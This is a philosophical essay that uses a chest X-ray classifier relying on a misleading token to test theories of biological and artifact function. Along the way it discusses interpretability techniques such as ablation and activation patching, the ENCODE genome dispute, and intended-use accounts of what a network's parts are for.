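The three networks are still different mechanisms. The first ignores the token, the second ignores the lesion, and anyone can tell which is which by editing one cue in a picture and checking the output. So Fodor is right about the loss here, but training involves more than the loss. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, and when the cues disagree for the first time, the network gives each answer 50%. If the token is so conspicuous that the network receives it as +2 or −2, its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the score. The token then supplies four-fifths of the score and determines the network's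 answer whenever the cues disagree. This preference results from how strongly each cue reaches the network, not from the labels.

### One exception in a thousand

Suppose next that the lesion cue is right in all of 1,000 training X-rays and the token is wrong in one. That X-ray now contributes a term to the loss that separates the cues. If they are equally conspicuous, the starting slopes are −0.500 for the lesion's weight and −0.499 for the token's, so the lesion's weight is slightly larger from the first update. When the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.01, the network still assigns a probability of only 51% to the correct label for the X-ray where the token is wrong.

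With the conspicuous token, that probability is only 5% when the average loss reaches 0.01. The network eventually fits the exception, because the exception comes to make up most of the remaining loss. But with a small, fixed step size, this takes roughly sixty times as many updates as reaching a loss of 0.01. A developer who stops training when the loss looks low enough will keep a network that follows the token.

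More training would fix that, but not if the lesion is also hard to read. The shadow might still match the label every time but be so faint that the network misreads it in one X-ray in a hundred, independently of the token's errors. Relying on the lesion alone would then give a loss of at least 0.056, compared with 0.008 for the token alone. The network's reading of the shadow would disagree with the token in about 11 X-rays per 1,000, and the token would be right in 10 of those. The best rule for this network would therefore follow the token however long training lasts, even though only the shadow always matches the label.

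Researchers who want a network to prefer one cue often add training examples in which the cues conflict. In Sober's terms, selection for one cue over the other requires a causal difference between them, and these examples create one. Researchers must still test the trained network to find out whether training has acted on that difference.

### Opposite verdicts on one detector

At the original training hospital, the token matches the label in 95% of X-rays, and the patients' ages could explain why. Older patients could be much more likely to be ill and also go to a separate clinic, which puts the token on the other side. Age would then explain both the token's position and the illness, and neither would cause the other.

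What does the network's token detector mean when it responds? On Neander's rule, training favoured the detector for responding to the token's position, because that is what sets it off. It has no sensitivity to illness that doesn't run through the picture, and the illness did not put the token there. On Millikan's rule, we look at the consumer, the part of the network that turns the signal into a probability. Raising the probability lowered the loss when the patient was ill, so the signal means that the patient is ill. The two rules can then disagree in either direction, as a bright scratch on the film that resembles a token makes clear:

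| What sets the detector off | The patient is | Neander's rule | Millikan's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token on the "ill" side | Ill | Correct | Correct |
| Token on the "ill" side | Healthy | Correct | Mistaken |
| Scratch on the film | Ill | Mistaken | Correct |
| Scratch on the film | Healthy | Mistaken | Mistaken |

The second row covers half the alarms at the new hospital. Millikan's rule therefore gives critics of shortcuts a standard, drawn from the network's own history, by which its response is wrong. The argument from proper functions gave them no such standard. Papineau would agree with Millikan. He thinks Neander reached her verdict on the frog by mistakenly assuming that a healthy animal's traits can't go wrong merely because the environment is unhelpful.

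Millikan's rule helps less than it seems to. It implies that the lesion detector also means that the patient is ill, so the detector is mistaken whenever the shadow is an old scar. At the training hospital it is mistaken four times as often as the token detector. The rule covers only whether a detector is wrong about a patient, which is a separate question from whether relying on it is legitimate. The rule also leaves some vertical indeterminacy. If a radiologist mislabelled a healthy patient as ill, agreeing with the mistake lowered the loss, so the consumer's success in training strictly depended on the label reading "ill".

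Neander's rule does treat the two cues differently. The illness causes the shadow, so responding to the shadow was a means of responding to the illness, and under her second clause the lesion detector is about the illness. The token detector is only about tokens. One could use this contrast to define a shortcut as estimating one thing from a signal about another. But if technicians move the token because the sickest patients are in bed, the illness also causes the token's position, and the contrast disappears. The causal definition of spuriousness failed in the same case.

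Paul Pietroski invented an example that is close to the network's case. His imaginary creatures, the kimu, are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state triggered by red things. The kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan accepts that on her theory the state means something like "fewer snorf this way". Pietroski replies that if you plant a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will walk up to it, which suggests that they see red and know nothing about snorf. Installing the X-ray network at the new hospital tests it in much the same way.

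Papineau answers that the story leaves out what else the inner state does. If the state only moves the kimu away from danger, it is reasonable to read it as being about danger. If it also guides them to apples and away from blood, all these uses require something red to be there. We can check how a network uses a detector in the same way. On this view, a token detector that feeds only the diagnosis would be about illness, while one that also helped the network identify which clinic took the X-ray would be about the token. The drawback is that adding a second task to the network could change what the detector means, and so whether it is mistaken about a given patient, without changing its response to any X-ray.

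### A horse, or a cow at night

The forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* applies the disjunction problem to interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Its two speakers, John and Steve, discuss a person who looks out of the window at night and mistakes a cow for a horse. A network might likewise contain a pattern of activity that responds to pictures of horses and also to some pictures of cows in the dark. Researchers who label such patterns by what they correlate with would have to call this one "horse or cow at night", and could not then call its response to the cow an error. John and Steve discuss solving this by asking what training optimized the pattern to do, though John does not commit to that solution.

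Several commenters were unconvinced. The commenter who judges perceptions by the predictions they lead to added that a concept in itself can't be right or wrong. The observer is wrong if they confidently expect a torch to reveal a horse and it reveals a cow. But if they give even odds to brown fur and to black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" accurately describes what the neuron means. The same commenter wanted to be able to call perceptions mistaken even when they concern things that made no difference to anyone's ancestors, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

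This works well for the output of the X-ray network, because a probability of illness is a prediction and the loss measures its error without reference to history. But the ranking of the two cues depends on which patients we score. The token alone predicts better than the lesion alone at the training hospital and worse at the new hospital. The objection also applies less well to a detector inside the network, which predicts nothing until other parts use its signal. And a classifier that outputs only the word "horse" has no further expectations for us to check, unlike a person who thinks "horse" and has expectations about fur and carrots.

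Another commenter accepted that selection matters but doubted that past selection could determine what counts as a malfunction. If nobody's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, there was never any selection against responding to one. The commenter proposed instead that a detector malfunctions if later selection will act against what it is doing now. Whether the token detector is malfunctioning today would then depend on whether the new hospital later retrains it.

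A third objection, which is harder to answer, came from a commenter who noted that training acts on the whole network, so the parts needn't correspond to sensible categories. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components that each respond to some jumble of horses, submarines and tarantula legs, as long as there were enough of them and they were properly arranged. It would be pointless to ask whether such a component misrepresents a cow. A further comment was that the jumble may come from the researchers' tools, which can pick out a pattern slightly different from the one the network uses. Researchers therefore need evidence that a detector is part of the network, rather than an artefact of their analysis, before they ask what it is for.

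### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a version of the problem that no experiment carried out so far could settle. He defined a thing as "grue" if it is examined before some future time *t* and is green, or is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence equally supports the claims that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue. But the second claim implies that emeralds first examined after *t* will be blue.

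The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that whether a color word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so we can't dismiss "grue" on that basis. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", so blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of "green" would be the one that mentions a time. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past predictions.

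A training set has the same weakness. All its X-rays fit the rule "a shadow means illness", but they fit the rule "a shadow means illness until 2040 and health afterwards" equally well. A definition of a shortcut based only on the fit between rules and training data gives no reason to choose the first. Neander's point about sensitivity does rule out the second for a network that receives no date, since the network can't respond to what it can't detect. Artiga, following Kim Sterelny, argues that strange properties of this kind are a problem for everyone and that it is unfair to hold them against theories of meaning in particular. The same applies to theories of function. But this defence doesn't cover the token, because the token is an ordinary object that anyone can see rather than a strange property.

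W. V. Quine's answer is less resigned than Goodman's. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he describes our sense of similarity as part of our animal inheritance, and presumably a product of natural selection so far as it fits the regularities of nature. Creatures that sorted the world by grue-like properties would have made worse predictions and left fewer descendants. This gives the human-likeness standard for shortcuts a justification it otherwise lacks, because features that seem natural to people have a long record of success.

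That record does not cover chest X-rays, since none of our ancestors survived by reading them. To an untrained eye, a bright metal token stands out far more than a faint shadow on the lung. Doctors prefer the shadow because of what medicine has found out about disease. This fits Quine's view that standards of similarity drawn from scientific theory would gradually replace the inborn ones. The philosopher Buckner argues that non-robust features, which networks can use but people can't see, are unnatural in Quine's sense, but that Quine's argument does not show they are unfit for science. Buckner thinks even Quine would probably have accepted them if relying on them led to better prediction and control.

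## Causal roles: what a feature contributes to a capacity

A selection history may fit two descriptions of what a network's response is for, and someone who has only the weights can't consult that history. The causal-role account avoids both problems by defining a part's function as what it contributes to something the whole system can do, whatever the part's history. Interpretability researchers already reason in much the same way. The difficulty is that a system can do many things, and the same part may help with one and interfere with another.

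### Cummins's definition

Selected-effect theorists hold that a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argues that this is true only of things people have made. Suppose an ancient building collapses, a fragment of stone lodges in a mosaic, and local people use its shadow to tell the time for centuries. Telling the time may well be the stone's function, but that doesn't explain why the stone is there.

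Cummins makes a similar point about the contractile vacuole, with which single-celled organisms in fresh water get rid of excess water. Some marine species have the vacuole too, although their problem is the opposite one. Each organism has a vacuole because its genes specify one, whatever the vacuole does there. Natural selection can remove bad genetic plans from the set, Cummins argues, but it can't alter a plan. (This argument is weaker for neural networks, because gradient descent alters the weights themselves.)

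For Cummins, what a function helps to explain is a capacity of the system that contains the part. With the letters changed, his definition is that a part *x* has the function of doing F in a system S, relative to an analysis A of S's capacity to do C, if and only if

1. *x* is capable of doing F in S; and
2. A appropriately and adequately explains S's capacity to do C, partly by citing *x*'s capacity to do F.

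The heart has the function of pumping relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and waste. Saying that its function is to make noise sounds wrong only because hardly anyone analyses a capacity that the noise contributes to. Similarly, on an assembly line that makes several products, using a particular skill may be a worker's function in making one product even if the skill is irrelevant to another.

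The capacity doesn't have to benefit anyone. Cummins thinks that if flying stopped helping pigeons survive, or even harmed them, biologists would still say that pigeons' wings have the function of enabling flight.

### Ablation, patching and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its outputs, relies heavily on two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, researchers switch off a part and measure how the network's performance changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy the activity of one part from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Both provide evidence that a part meets Cummins's second condition, which is that its activity belongs in the explanation of the capacity.

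In the two-cue X-ray network, a patient who has a shadow on the lung but whose token is on the "healthy" side gets a 17% probability of illness. Patching in the token response from an X-ray with the token on the other side raises the estimate to 99%. Patching in the lesion response from an X-ray without a shadow lowers it from 17% to 1%. The estimate depends on both responses, but more on the token response.

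A circuit is a group of connected parts that together explain a capacity. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic analysed how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which seems to take two steps to answer correctly with "Austin". The researchers built a substitute for some of the model's machinery, made of units that respond to recognisable things, and traced how strongly the units influenced one another. Units that respond to Dallas activated units for Texas, and units that respond to the word "capital" activated others that favour naming a capital city. Together, these made "Austin" the most likely answer. To test this explanation on the model itself, the researchers suppressed the activity for Texas and put in activity for California, and the model's output became "Sacramento".

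This is a functional analysis in Cummins's sense. The system is the language model, the capacity is completing such sentences, and the function of the units for Texas is to supply the state. The analysis doesn't depend on how training produced those units or on whether anyone wanted them.

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, points out that descriptions of a part can include more or less of its surroundings. We can describe the heart as contracting, expelling blood, pumping blood through the circulatory system, or distributing oxygen to the body. It can contract on its own, but it can't distribute oxygen without blood vessels and a supply of oxygen. Similarly, we can describe the token response as adding 2.94 to the network's score or subtracting 2.94 from it, as raising or lowering the estimated probability of illness, or as helping to diagnose patients. It changes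 the score and the estimate in the same way at both hospitals, but it helps with diagnosis only at the training hospital, because its help depends on where the technicians put the token.

### The same response at two hospitals

Ablation can measure these contributions. Setting the token's input to zero leaves a network that uses only the lesion cue. The lesion's weight of 1.39 is already the best weight for using that cue alone, so the network needs no retraining.

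| Response switched off | Loss, training hospital | Loss, new hospital | Accuracy, training hospital | Accuracy, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 1.16 | 95% | 50% |
| Token | 0.50 | 0.50 | 80% | 80% |
| Lesion | 0.20 | 1.52 | 95% | 50% |
| Both | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |

The token response has a function relative to the capacity to diagnose the training hospital's patients, and losing it harms diagnosis there more than losing the lesion response does. At the new hospital, it interferes with diagnosis. The weights are identical in both places, so whether the response has a function changes only because the capacity in question changes. Two people who disagree about whether the token response is functional may both have read the table correctly but have different patients in mind.

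Strictly speaking, the intact network has no capacity to diagnose the new hospital's patients, since its accuracy there is no better than chance. We could still analyse how it produces so many confident wrong answers, and the token response would have a function relative to that behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal-role analysis can also give part of an organism a function in producing disease or death. Some commentators count this in the account's favour, while others think it too far from what biologists normally mean by "function".

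The figures also depend on how researchers switch the response off. They could replace the token's input with that from another X-ray, picked at random, instead of setting it to zero. At the training hospital, the loss would then rise to 1.16 instead of 0.50, because the network would still rely on the token after it had become uninformative. At the new hospital, the average loss would stay the same, because the tokens there are already uninformative. So the response appears harmful at the new hospital when researchers zero the input, but appears to make no difference when they replace it at random. The results differ because zeroing compares the network with one that ignores tokens, whereas random replacement compares it with one that relies on meaningless tokens. Researchers who report what a part "contributes" therefore have to state the comparison as well as the capacity.

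### Parts that back each other up

An ablation that switches off one part at a time can miss parts that do the same job, because it tests only whether the system can manage without each part. Cummins raises a related problem for the philosopher Ernest Nagel's analysis of functions in terms of necessary conditions. The left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, but a person with a healthy right kidney can manage without it. Cummins's own definition handles this case, because a part can help explain a capacity without being necessary for it.

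Suppose both cues match the label in every X-ray, and the network has a weight of 1.5 for each. Switching off either response alone leaves every answer correct, while switching off both reduces accuracy to 50%. Someone who tested the responses one at a time and counted errors would conclude that neither did anything. But the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.20 when either response is switched off, so measuring it would show that each has an effect.

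The table shows that switching off the lesion response in the ordinary two-cue network has no effect on accuracy at either hospital, because the network follows the token whenever the cues disagree. But once the token response is off, accuracy is 80% with the lesion response and 50% without it. A developer who deleted every part that seemed useless in an accuracy test would remove the network's only means of diagnosing patients at the new hospital.

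Language models also have backup components. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They found components that copy the recipient's name into the answer. When they switched these off, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other components took over. Switching off parts in combination can reveal such backups, but even 20 parts have more than a million combinations.

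### Does everything have a function?

A common objection to the causal-role account is that it attributes functions to too many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives Paul Griffiths's example of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. Critics have also complained that, on this account, clouds would have the function of making rain, and the heart would have the function of giving an animal a certain weight.

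Cummins replies that most analyses of this kind explain very little. An analysis is more interesting if the parts have capacities that are simpler than the one being explained and different in kind, and if they must be organised in a complex way to produce it. The circulatory system makes a throbbing noise because its parts make noises, so an analysis of that capacity does badly on all three criteria. But Cummins admits that the criteria are matters of degree, so there is no sharp line between functions and other effects.

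Amundson and Lauder (1994), in *Function Without Purpose*, defend the causal-role account by looking at how anatomists use it. An analysis of how a fish's jaw crushes snails explains little if one strong muscle simply forces two bones together. It explains much more if the jaw rolls and grinds, and many weaker muscles have to pull in different directions at the right moments. Amundson and Lauder argue that scientists don't in practice analyse clouds or earthquakes this way, so these examples are objections only to a definition meant to capture ordinary speech.

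Craver is more specific about organisation. He borrows William Wimsatt's conditions for a whole that is no more than the sum of its parts, and illustrates them with a glass of gin. Stirring the gin does not change its volume, and pouring some out only reduces it. The heart, kidneys and arteries cannot be rearranged as freely, because they have to interact in the right places and at the right times.

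By this standard, the two-cue network is rather like the gin. Its score is the sum of two independent contributions, so it has little organisation. The circuit for the Dallas sentence has more because its steps build on one another. But an organised mechanism can also produce a shortcut. A network might locate the token, compare its position with the edges of the picture, work out which clinic took the X-ray, and estimate the patient's risk from that. An analysis of this mechanism would satisfy both Cummins and Craver, but the mechanism would still be useless at a hospital with different practices. Their restrictions give a reason to reject the dirt in the pipe, but not the token.

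### Can a part malfunction?

Cummins denies that a heart unable to pump has the function of pumping, so his account does not allow for malfunction. Neander and Millikan also argue that biologists classify such an organ as a heart because of what it is supposed to do, and therefore need selected-effect functions to identify it as a heart at all.

Amundson and Lauder reject this further argument. Anatomists identify a vertebrate heart by its connections to other organs, its microscopic structure and its origin in the embryo. They could recognise a severely malformed heart from its tissue even if it had never pumped blood. The panda's "thumb" is anatomically an enlarged wrist bone, regardless of how the panda uses it. Researchers can similarly identify part of a network by its position and by following it through the training checkpoints, without first deciding what it is for.

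This explains how a malformed heart can still be a heart, but not why anything is wrong with it. Amundson and Lauder accept that the causal-role account has no notion of purpose or dysfunction, but think anatomists don't need one. Craver tries to provide something closer to a standard by comparing a broken part with the role that parts of its type play in a type of mechanism, as that mechanism generally or "preferably" works.

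Suppose a hospital group installs a hundred copies of the X-ray network, and a damaged file sets the token's weight to zero in one of them. That copy is faulty compared with how the network generally works, even though it is the only one that does well at the new hospital. The other 99 are not faulty by this standard, because their token responses do what such responses usually do. The 99 may all be defective if we instead compare them with how we would prefer a diagnostic network to work. But that comparison depends on someone's preference, which a theory of function was supposed to replace.

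### The ENCODE dispute

The two accounts of function helped clear up a public dispute among biologists. In September 2012, ENCODE, an international project to identify every functional element in the human genome, published a series of papers. The review *Genomic and Epigenomic Insights into Nutrition and Brain Disorders* recounts that the project drew on 1,640 data sets and 147 cell types, and assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome. Only about 2% of the genome codes for proteins. According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, the media gave a lot of attention to reports that ENCODE had disproved the existence of large amounts of useless DNA.

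The 80% figure was so high because a stretch of DNA could qualify by taking part in a single kind of biochemical event, such as the copying of DNA into RNA, in a single type of cell. *On causal roles and selected effects* objects that although working genes show such activity, it doesn't follow that everything with such activity matters to the organism, because some activity in cells is just noise. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* repeats a comparison with a car hitting a pedestrian. By ENCODE's reasoning, the function of the car's bonnet would be to injure the pedestrian, and the function of the pedestrian would be to dent the bonnet.

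The best-known attack came from Dan Graur and colleagues in 2013. *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, a reply to them, criticizes their sarcasm and says their main argument is that about 90% of the genome appears not to be conserved. In other words, the sequence there seems to have changed freely over time, which suggests selection was not preserving it.

In *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014) trace much of the confusion to the word "function", which can refer to what a stretch of DNA does (its causal role) or why it is there (its selected effect). ENCODE had measured activity, which is at most evidence of a causal role. To show that the DNA was not junk in the evolutionary sense, it would have needed evidence of selection. Doolittle and colleagues would keep "function" for selected effects and use "role",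 "activity" or "effect" for everything else. They note that many biologists would say that a gene functions in the progression of a disease, but would balk at saying that the gene's function is to contribute to the disease.

A later paper from the project, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, defines functional elements as those that specify either molecular products or biochemical activities with "mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". The part about activities is close to a causal-role definition, with gene or genome regulation as the capacity.

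Separating the two senses did not settle how much of the genome selection has preserved. The reply to Graur argues that conservation is relative, and that critics measure it against stretches of DNA whose lack of function is in question. Adey, Maddock and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Transcription in the Human Genome Exceeds Background Noise*, tried to measure the noise. They used a neural network to predict where cells would start copying DNA into RNA in the real genome and in altered versions of it. It predicted 2.26 million starting points in the real genome, 520,000 when they reversed the sequence, and only 101 when they shuffled all the letters. So noise doesn't seem able to explain most of the copying. But Adey and colleagues allow that the excess could come from a bias in mutation instead of selection. The question is still open, but it is now about evidence rather than the meaning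 of "function".

### Whether disputes over shortcuts have the same form

Researchers may find a detector in a network that responds to the metal token and conclude that the network uses the token for diagnosis. This repeats ENCODE's mistake of inferring function from activity, since a detector can be active without affecting the answer. Ablation and patching test whether the detector has a causal role. Retraining the network on shuffled tokens, a control much like the scrambled genomes, tests whether the response developed because tokens predicted illness. One researcher may call the detector functional because ablating it changes the answer, while another denies that it is functional because the response was a by-product of training. They can agree on all the facts once they say which sense of "function" they mean.

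Doolittle and colleagues' distinction about disease genes is also useful here. The token response functions in the misdiagnosis of patients at the new hospital, but misdiagnosing them is not its selected-effect function.

The main dispute over the token differs from the ENCODE dispute, in which critics used the stricter selected-effect sense of function to deny that active DNA was functional. Ablation shows that the token response contributes to diagnosis at the training hospital. If training counts as selection, the response also persists because of that contribution, so it meets the selected-effect standard as well as the causal-role one. A critic can accept this and still call the dependency spurious, because the critic wants a network that diagnoses patients elsewhere, or one that does so from their lungs. That is a disagreement about which capacity the network ought to have, and the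 critic will have to defend the choice by appeal to what people intend to use the network for.

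## Intended use as the source of the standard

People design, sell and use networks, and their purposes may be the standard that critics of shortcuts have been applying. Intentions are central to the separate philosophical literature on artifacts, meaning objects that people make.

### The functions of tools

On the simplest view, an object has the function of doing F if somebody designs, produces or uses it with the intention that it do F. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* describes two kinds of case that this view handles well and a selected-effect theory doesn't. Gideon Sundback's first zipper already had the function of fastening clothes, though it had no ancestors. An amulet can have the function of warding off the evil eye although no amulet has ever done so, which philosophers call a phantom function.

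The view has trouble with useful effects that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a tribe's sense of identity without anyone in the tribe intending it. The sociologist Robert Merton called such effects latent functions, and Artiga points out that anthropologists would miss a good deal if they studied only the intended ones. Similarly, a response inside a network may help the network's users for years before anyone discovers it.

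Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed a more careful theory in their 2010 book *Technical Functions*. They start from a use plan, which is a series of actions that reaches a goal with the help of an object. The plan for the X-ray network might be to take a picture, run the network on it, and send the patient to a doctor if the probability of illness is high. On their theory, a person may ascribe to an object the function of doing F, relative to a use plan, if

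1. the person believes that the object can do F when someone carries out the plan, and that this would help the plan succeed;
2. the person can justify both beliefs; and
3. whoever developed the plan chose the object for its capacity to do F and communicated the plan to other people.

Under the second condition, wanting a network to have a function isn't enough to give it that function. A new hospital might rely on the seller's test results to justify saying that the network's function is to estimate the risk of illness. Once the hospital's own tests show an accuracy of 50%, it can no longer justify saying this about the network's use on its own patients. That seems right for the network as a whole, but the theory doesn't extend to the network's response to the token, because nobody chose that response for any purpose and no use plan includes it.

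### Components that nobody knew about

In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the July 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, Iwan Williams (2026) tries to extend intended functions to the components of opaque neural networks. Williams is answering an objection that the philosopher Hurshman raised in 2024. A car's engineers know what a piston is and include it to do a job, but a neural network's engineers usually have no beliefs about what any particular component does. Since they can't intend an unknown component to do anything, Hurshman concluded that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions.

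Williams replies that the intention only has to concern the whole system. The definition of a deployment function has two steps:

- A system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

If intended use sets the standard, a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if training only taught it to predict the next word. Any part of the chatbot that helps produce those answers also has a function, whether or not anyone has identified that part.

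Williams's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. Modern researchers traced this durability to minerals that form tiny plates and resist fractures. Roman builders could not have known about the plates, but they intended their concrete to withstand the sea, so Williams holds that the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

The example is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the minerals get their function from intention. Builders could see which harbour walls survived, and may have kept using a recipe because its walls lasted. In that case the minerals also have a history of selection, and a selected-effect theorist can reach the same verdict. Artiga's dual-aspect theory combines intention and selection. In a paradigm case, an artifact's function is an effect that partly explains why people have kept reproducing objects of that type, and for which someone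 now designs, makes or intends to use the object. A first wall that nobody had copied would meet only the condition about intention, so it would not be a paradigm case.

Networks offer clearer cases in which intention and history diverge. If a program draws a network's weights at random and a hospital starts using the network for diagnosis, its response to the token has no selected-effect function, but that response acquires a deployment function as soon as it helps with the diagnoses. The same is true of a student network whose training rewarded it only for matching its teacher. A regulator with only the weights file would need to find out how a hospital uses the network, but not how developers trained it.

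### The token under different uses

The ablation results for the two-cue network show whether the response to the token contributes to a given use. In this table, the loss measures how far people's final estimates of illness are from the patients' actual condition, so a response contributes if switching it off raises the loss.

| Intended use | Loss with the token response | Loss without it | Does the response have a deployment function? |
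|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis at the training hospital | 0.16 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Diagnosis at the new hospital | 1.16 | 0.50 | No |
| Both hospitals, with a quarter of patients at the new one | 0.41 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Both hospitals, with half of patients at the new one | 0.66 | 0.50 | No |
| Second opinion for a training-hospital doctor who knows the token's position | 0.26 | 0.16 | No |

In the first two rows, as most people would expect, relying on the token is legitimate at the hospital where it helps and illegitimate at the hospital where it doesn't. The next two rows are odder. If one company runs both hospitals and intends the network to serve all their patients, the response has a function as long as fewer than about 34% of those patients go to the new hospital. It could lose that function if the new hospital opened another ward, even if the network and everyone's intentions stayed the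 same.

It is less clear whether the response malfunctions at the new hospital. On Williams's account, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its "characteristic contribution", which Williams counts as an advantage over Cummins's account. But a component that contributes nothing has no function on the definition above, so it cannot fail to perform one. The word "characteristic" must therefore refer to what the component does on other occasions or in other copies of the network. Suppose a hundred hospitals use the network, and only one of them places its tokens differently from the training hospital. The response malfunctions there because it fails to do what it characteristically does. If all the others also place their tokens differently, the response characteristically does harm and no longer counts as malfunctioning. Whether it malfunctions at one hospital would then depend on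 how the other hospitals place their tokens.

The fault is easier to identify in the network as a whole, because the new hospital uses it to diagnose patients and it misdiagnoses half of them. The argument from proper functions implied that nothing in the network had failed, but on the deployment account the network fails at its function, and the ablation shows which response makes it fail. The hospital can remove the response for that reason without first deciding whether the response itself is broken.

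### Vague and conflicting intentions

A standard based on intentions is no more definite than those intentions. The network's developers may have meant it to detect lung disease without ever considering a hospital that puts its tokens elsewhere. If asked, they would almost certainly have said that the network should work there, but people would say that of any hospital. If the standard covers every hospital they would have liked to serve, the lesion cue is illegitimate too, because it fails wherever most shadows on the lung are old scars.

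Intentions can also be vague about what the output is for. Suppose the training hospital's contract requires only that the network "detect illness". If this means giving a yes or no answer, the lesion response has no deployment function at that hospital, because switching it off changes none of the answers, even though everyone regards the lesion as the legitimate cue. If it means estimating a probability, the response does have a deployment function, because switching it off raises the loss.

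A critic could make the intention more specific and say that the network should diagnose patients *from their lungs*. The token response would then contribute nothing to the intended use at either hospital, however many correct answers it produced. This writes the relevance frame into the intention, which is fair if the hospital wrote the requirement down before it bought the network. But people often start to care how a network reaches its answers only when they discover something like the token. If an intention formed at that point counts, then objecting to a feature makes it illegitimate, so no objection could be mistaken.

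People may also want different things from the same network. Its developers want to sell it to many hospitals, the training hospital wants good diagnoses for its own patients, and a doctor there may want new evidence. The last row of the table shows how the doctor's purpose can conflict with the hospital's. Suppose the token's position depends only on whether technicians X-rayed the patient in bed, which the doctor already knows. For a patient in bed with no shadow on the lung, the network correctly reports an 83% probability of illness. A doctor who treats this figure as new evidence and then adjusts it for the bed counts the bed twice and arrives at 99%. With the token response switched off, the network reports 20% because there is no shadow, and the doctor who adjusts that for the bed gets the correct 83%.

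The hospital and the doctor are both right about their own use of the network. Williams allows functions to come from designing, deploying or using a system, so the network has both functions at once, and the token response serves one while hindering the other. Neither the definition nor anything about how the network works determines which function takes priority, but a contract, a law or a conversation between the doctor and the hospital's managers could.

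The remaining complaint is that the deployment account makes a shortcut legitimate wherever it serves the intended use, but that consequence is acceptable. If someone built a house inland with blocks from a Roman harbour wall, the mineral plates would still be there, but they would no longer have the function of protecting anything from the sea. Usefulness depends on where people use a thing, and networks are probably no exception. The critic can still warn the training hospital that its accuracy depends on a habit of its technicians. If the hospital plans to keep the network for ten years, it should estimate how many patients in that time will arrive after the habit has changed. The 34% threshold applies here too, so a hospital that expects the change in the second year should not rely on the token.

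### What biology still contributes

Once intention supplies the standard, the two main biological accounts are no longer needed to determine what the network ought to do. A selection history still explains why the network responds to the token at all, and the new hospital could use it to predict trouble before the network misdiagnosed anyone. The causal-role account is harder to do without, because Williams's definition of a component's function is essentially Cummins's, with the intended use as the capacity to be explained. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a paper on explaining the behaviour of neural networks, likewise holds that finding out whether a network fulfils its function requires breaking it down into components and seeing what they contribute.

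Some philosophers of biology think a part's current contribution to a system can set a standard for how the part should work, regardless of its history or anyone's intentions. If a network had its own goals, or maintained itself as an animal does, its responses might have functions that didn't depend on what people wanted from them.

### Contributions to an organism's goals

Christopher Boorse defended an early version of this idea in the 1970s, on which a part's function is what it contributes to the goal of a goal-directed system. Feedback is one way to explain goal-directedness without mentioning minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Norbert Wiener and colleagues proposed in 1943 that a purpose is just behaviour controlled by feedback, as when a warm-blooded animal keeps its temperature steady.

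Training fits this description quite well, since it keeps adjusting the weights to lower the loss. But the token response helps lower the loss at the training hospital, so this doesn't help critics of the response. After training, developers usually freeze the weights, which ends the feedback. At the new hospital, the network would make the same mistake on its thousandth patient as on its first, so in this sense it has no goal there that the response could frustrate.

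In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini reject Boorse's version partly because a system can be goal-directed without its parts having functions, and vice versa. They defend a newer version, which Piccinini developed with Corey Maley, that defines a function as a regular contribution by parts of a certain type to an organism's goals. These goals are survival, development, reproduction and helping others, and organisms must pursue them for their kind to continue. Because the contribution must be regular, lucky effects don't count as functions. If a headache sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys their office, headaches don't gain the function of saving people from bombs.

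An X-ray classifier has none of these goals, because it doesn't need to do anything to stay in existence. *Rethinking Functions* (Dong and Piccinini 2024) therefore bases an artifact's function on its users' goals instead. An artifact or one of its features has whatever function it regularly performs for them, even if it came about by accident. For networks, this account is very close to Williams's and has the same difficulties when users disagree.

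Dong and Piccinini propose that an effect could qualify as a function if it is regular and important enough for natural selection to act on it, whether or not selection ever has. For a network, we can replace natural selection with further training. Training on the training hospital's X-rays would build up the token response from nothing, while training on the new hospital's X-rays would weaken it. The response therefore has a function at the training hospital and none at the new one, which agrees with the first two rows of the table.

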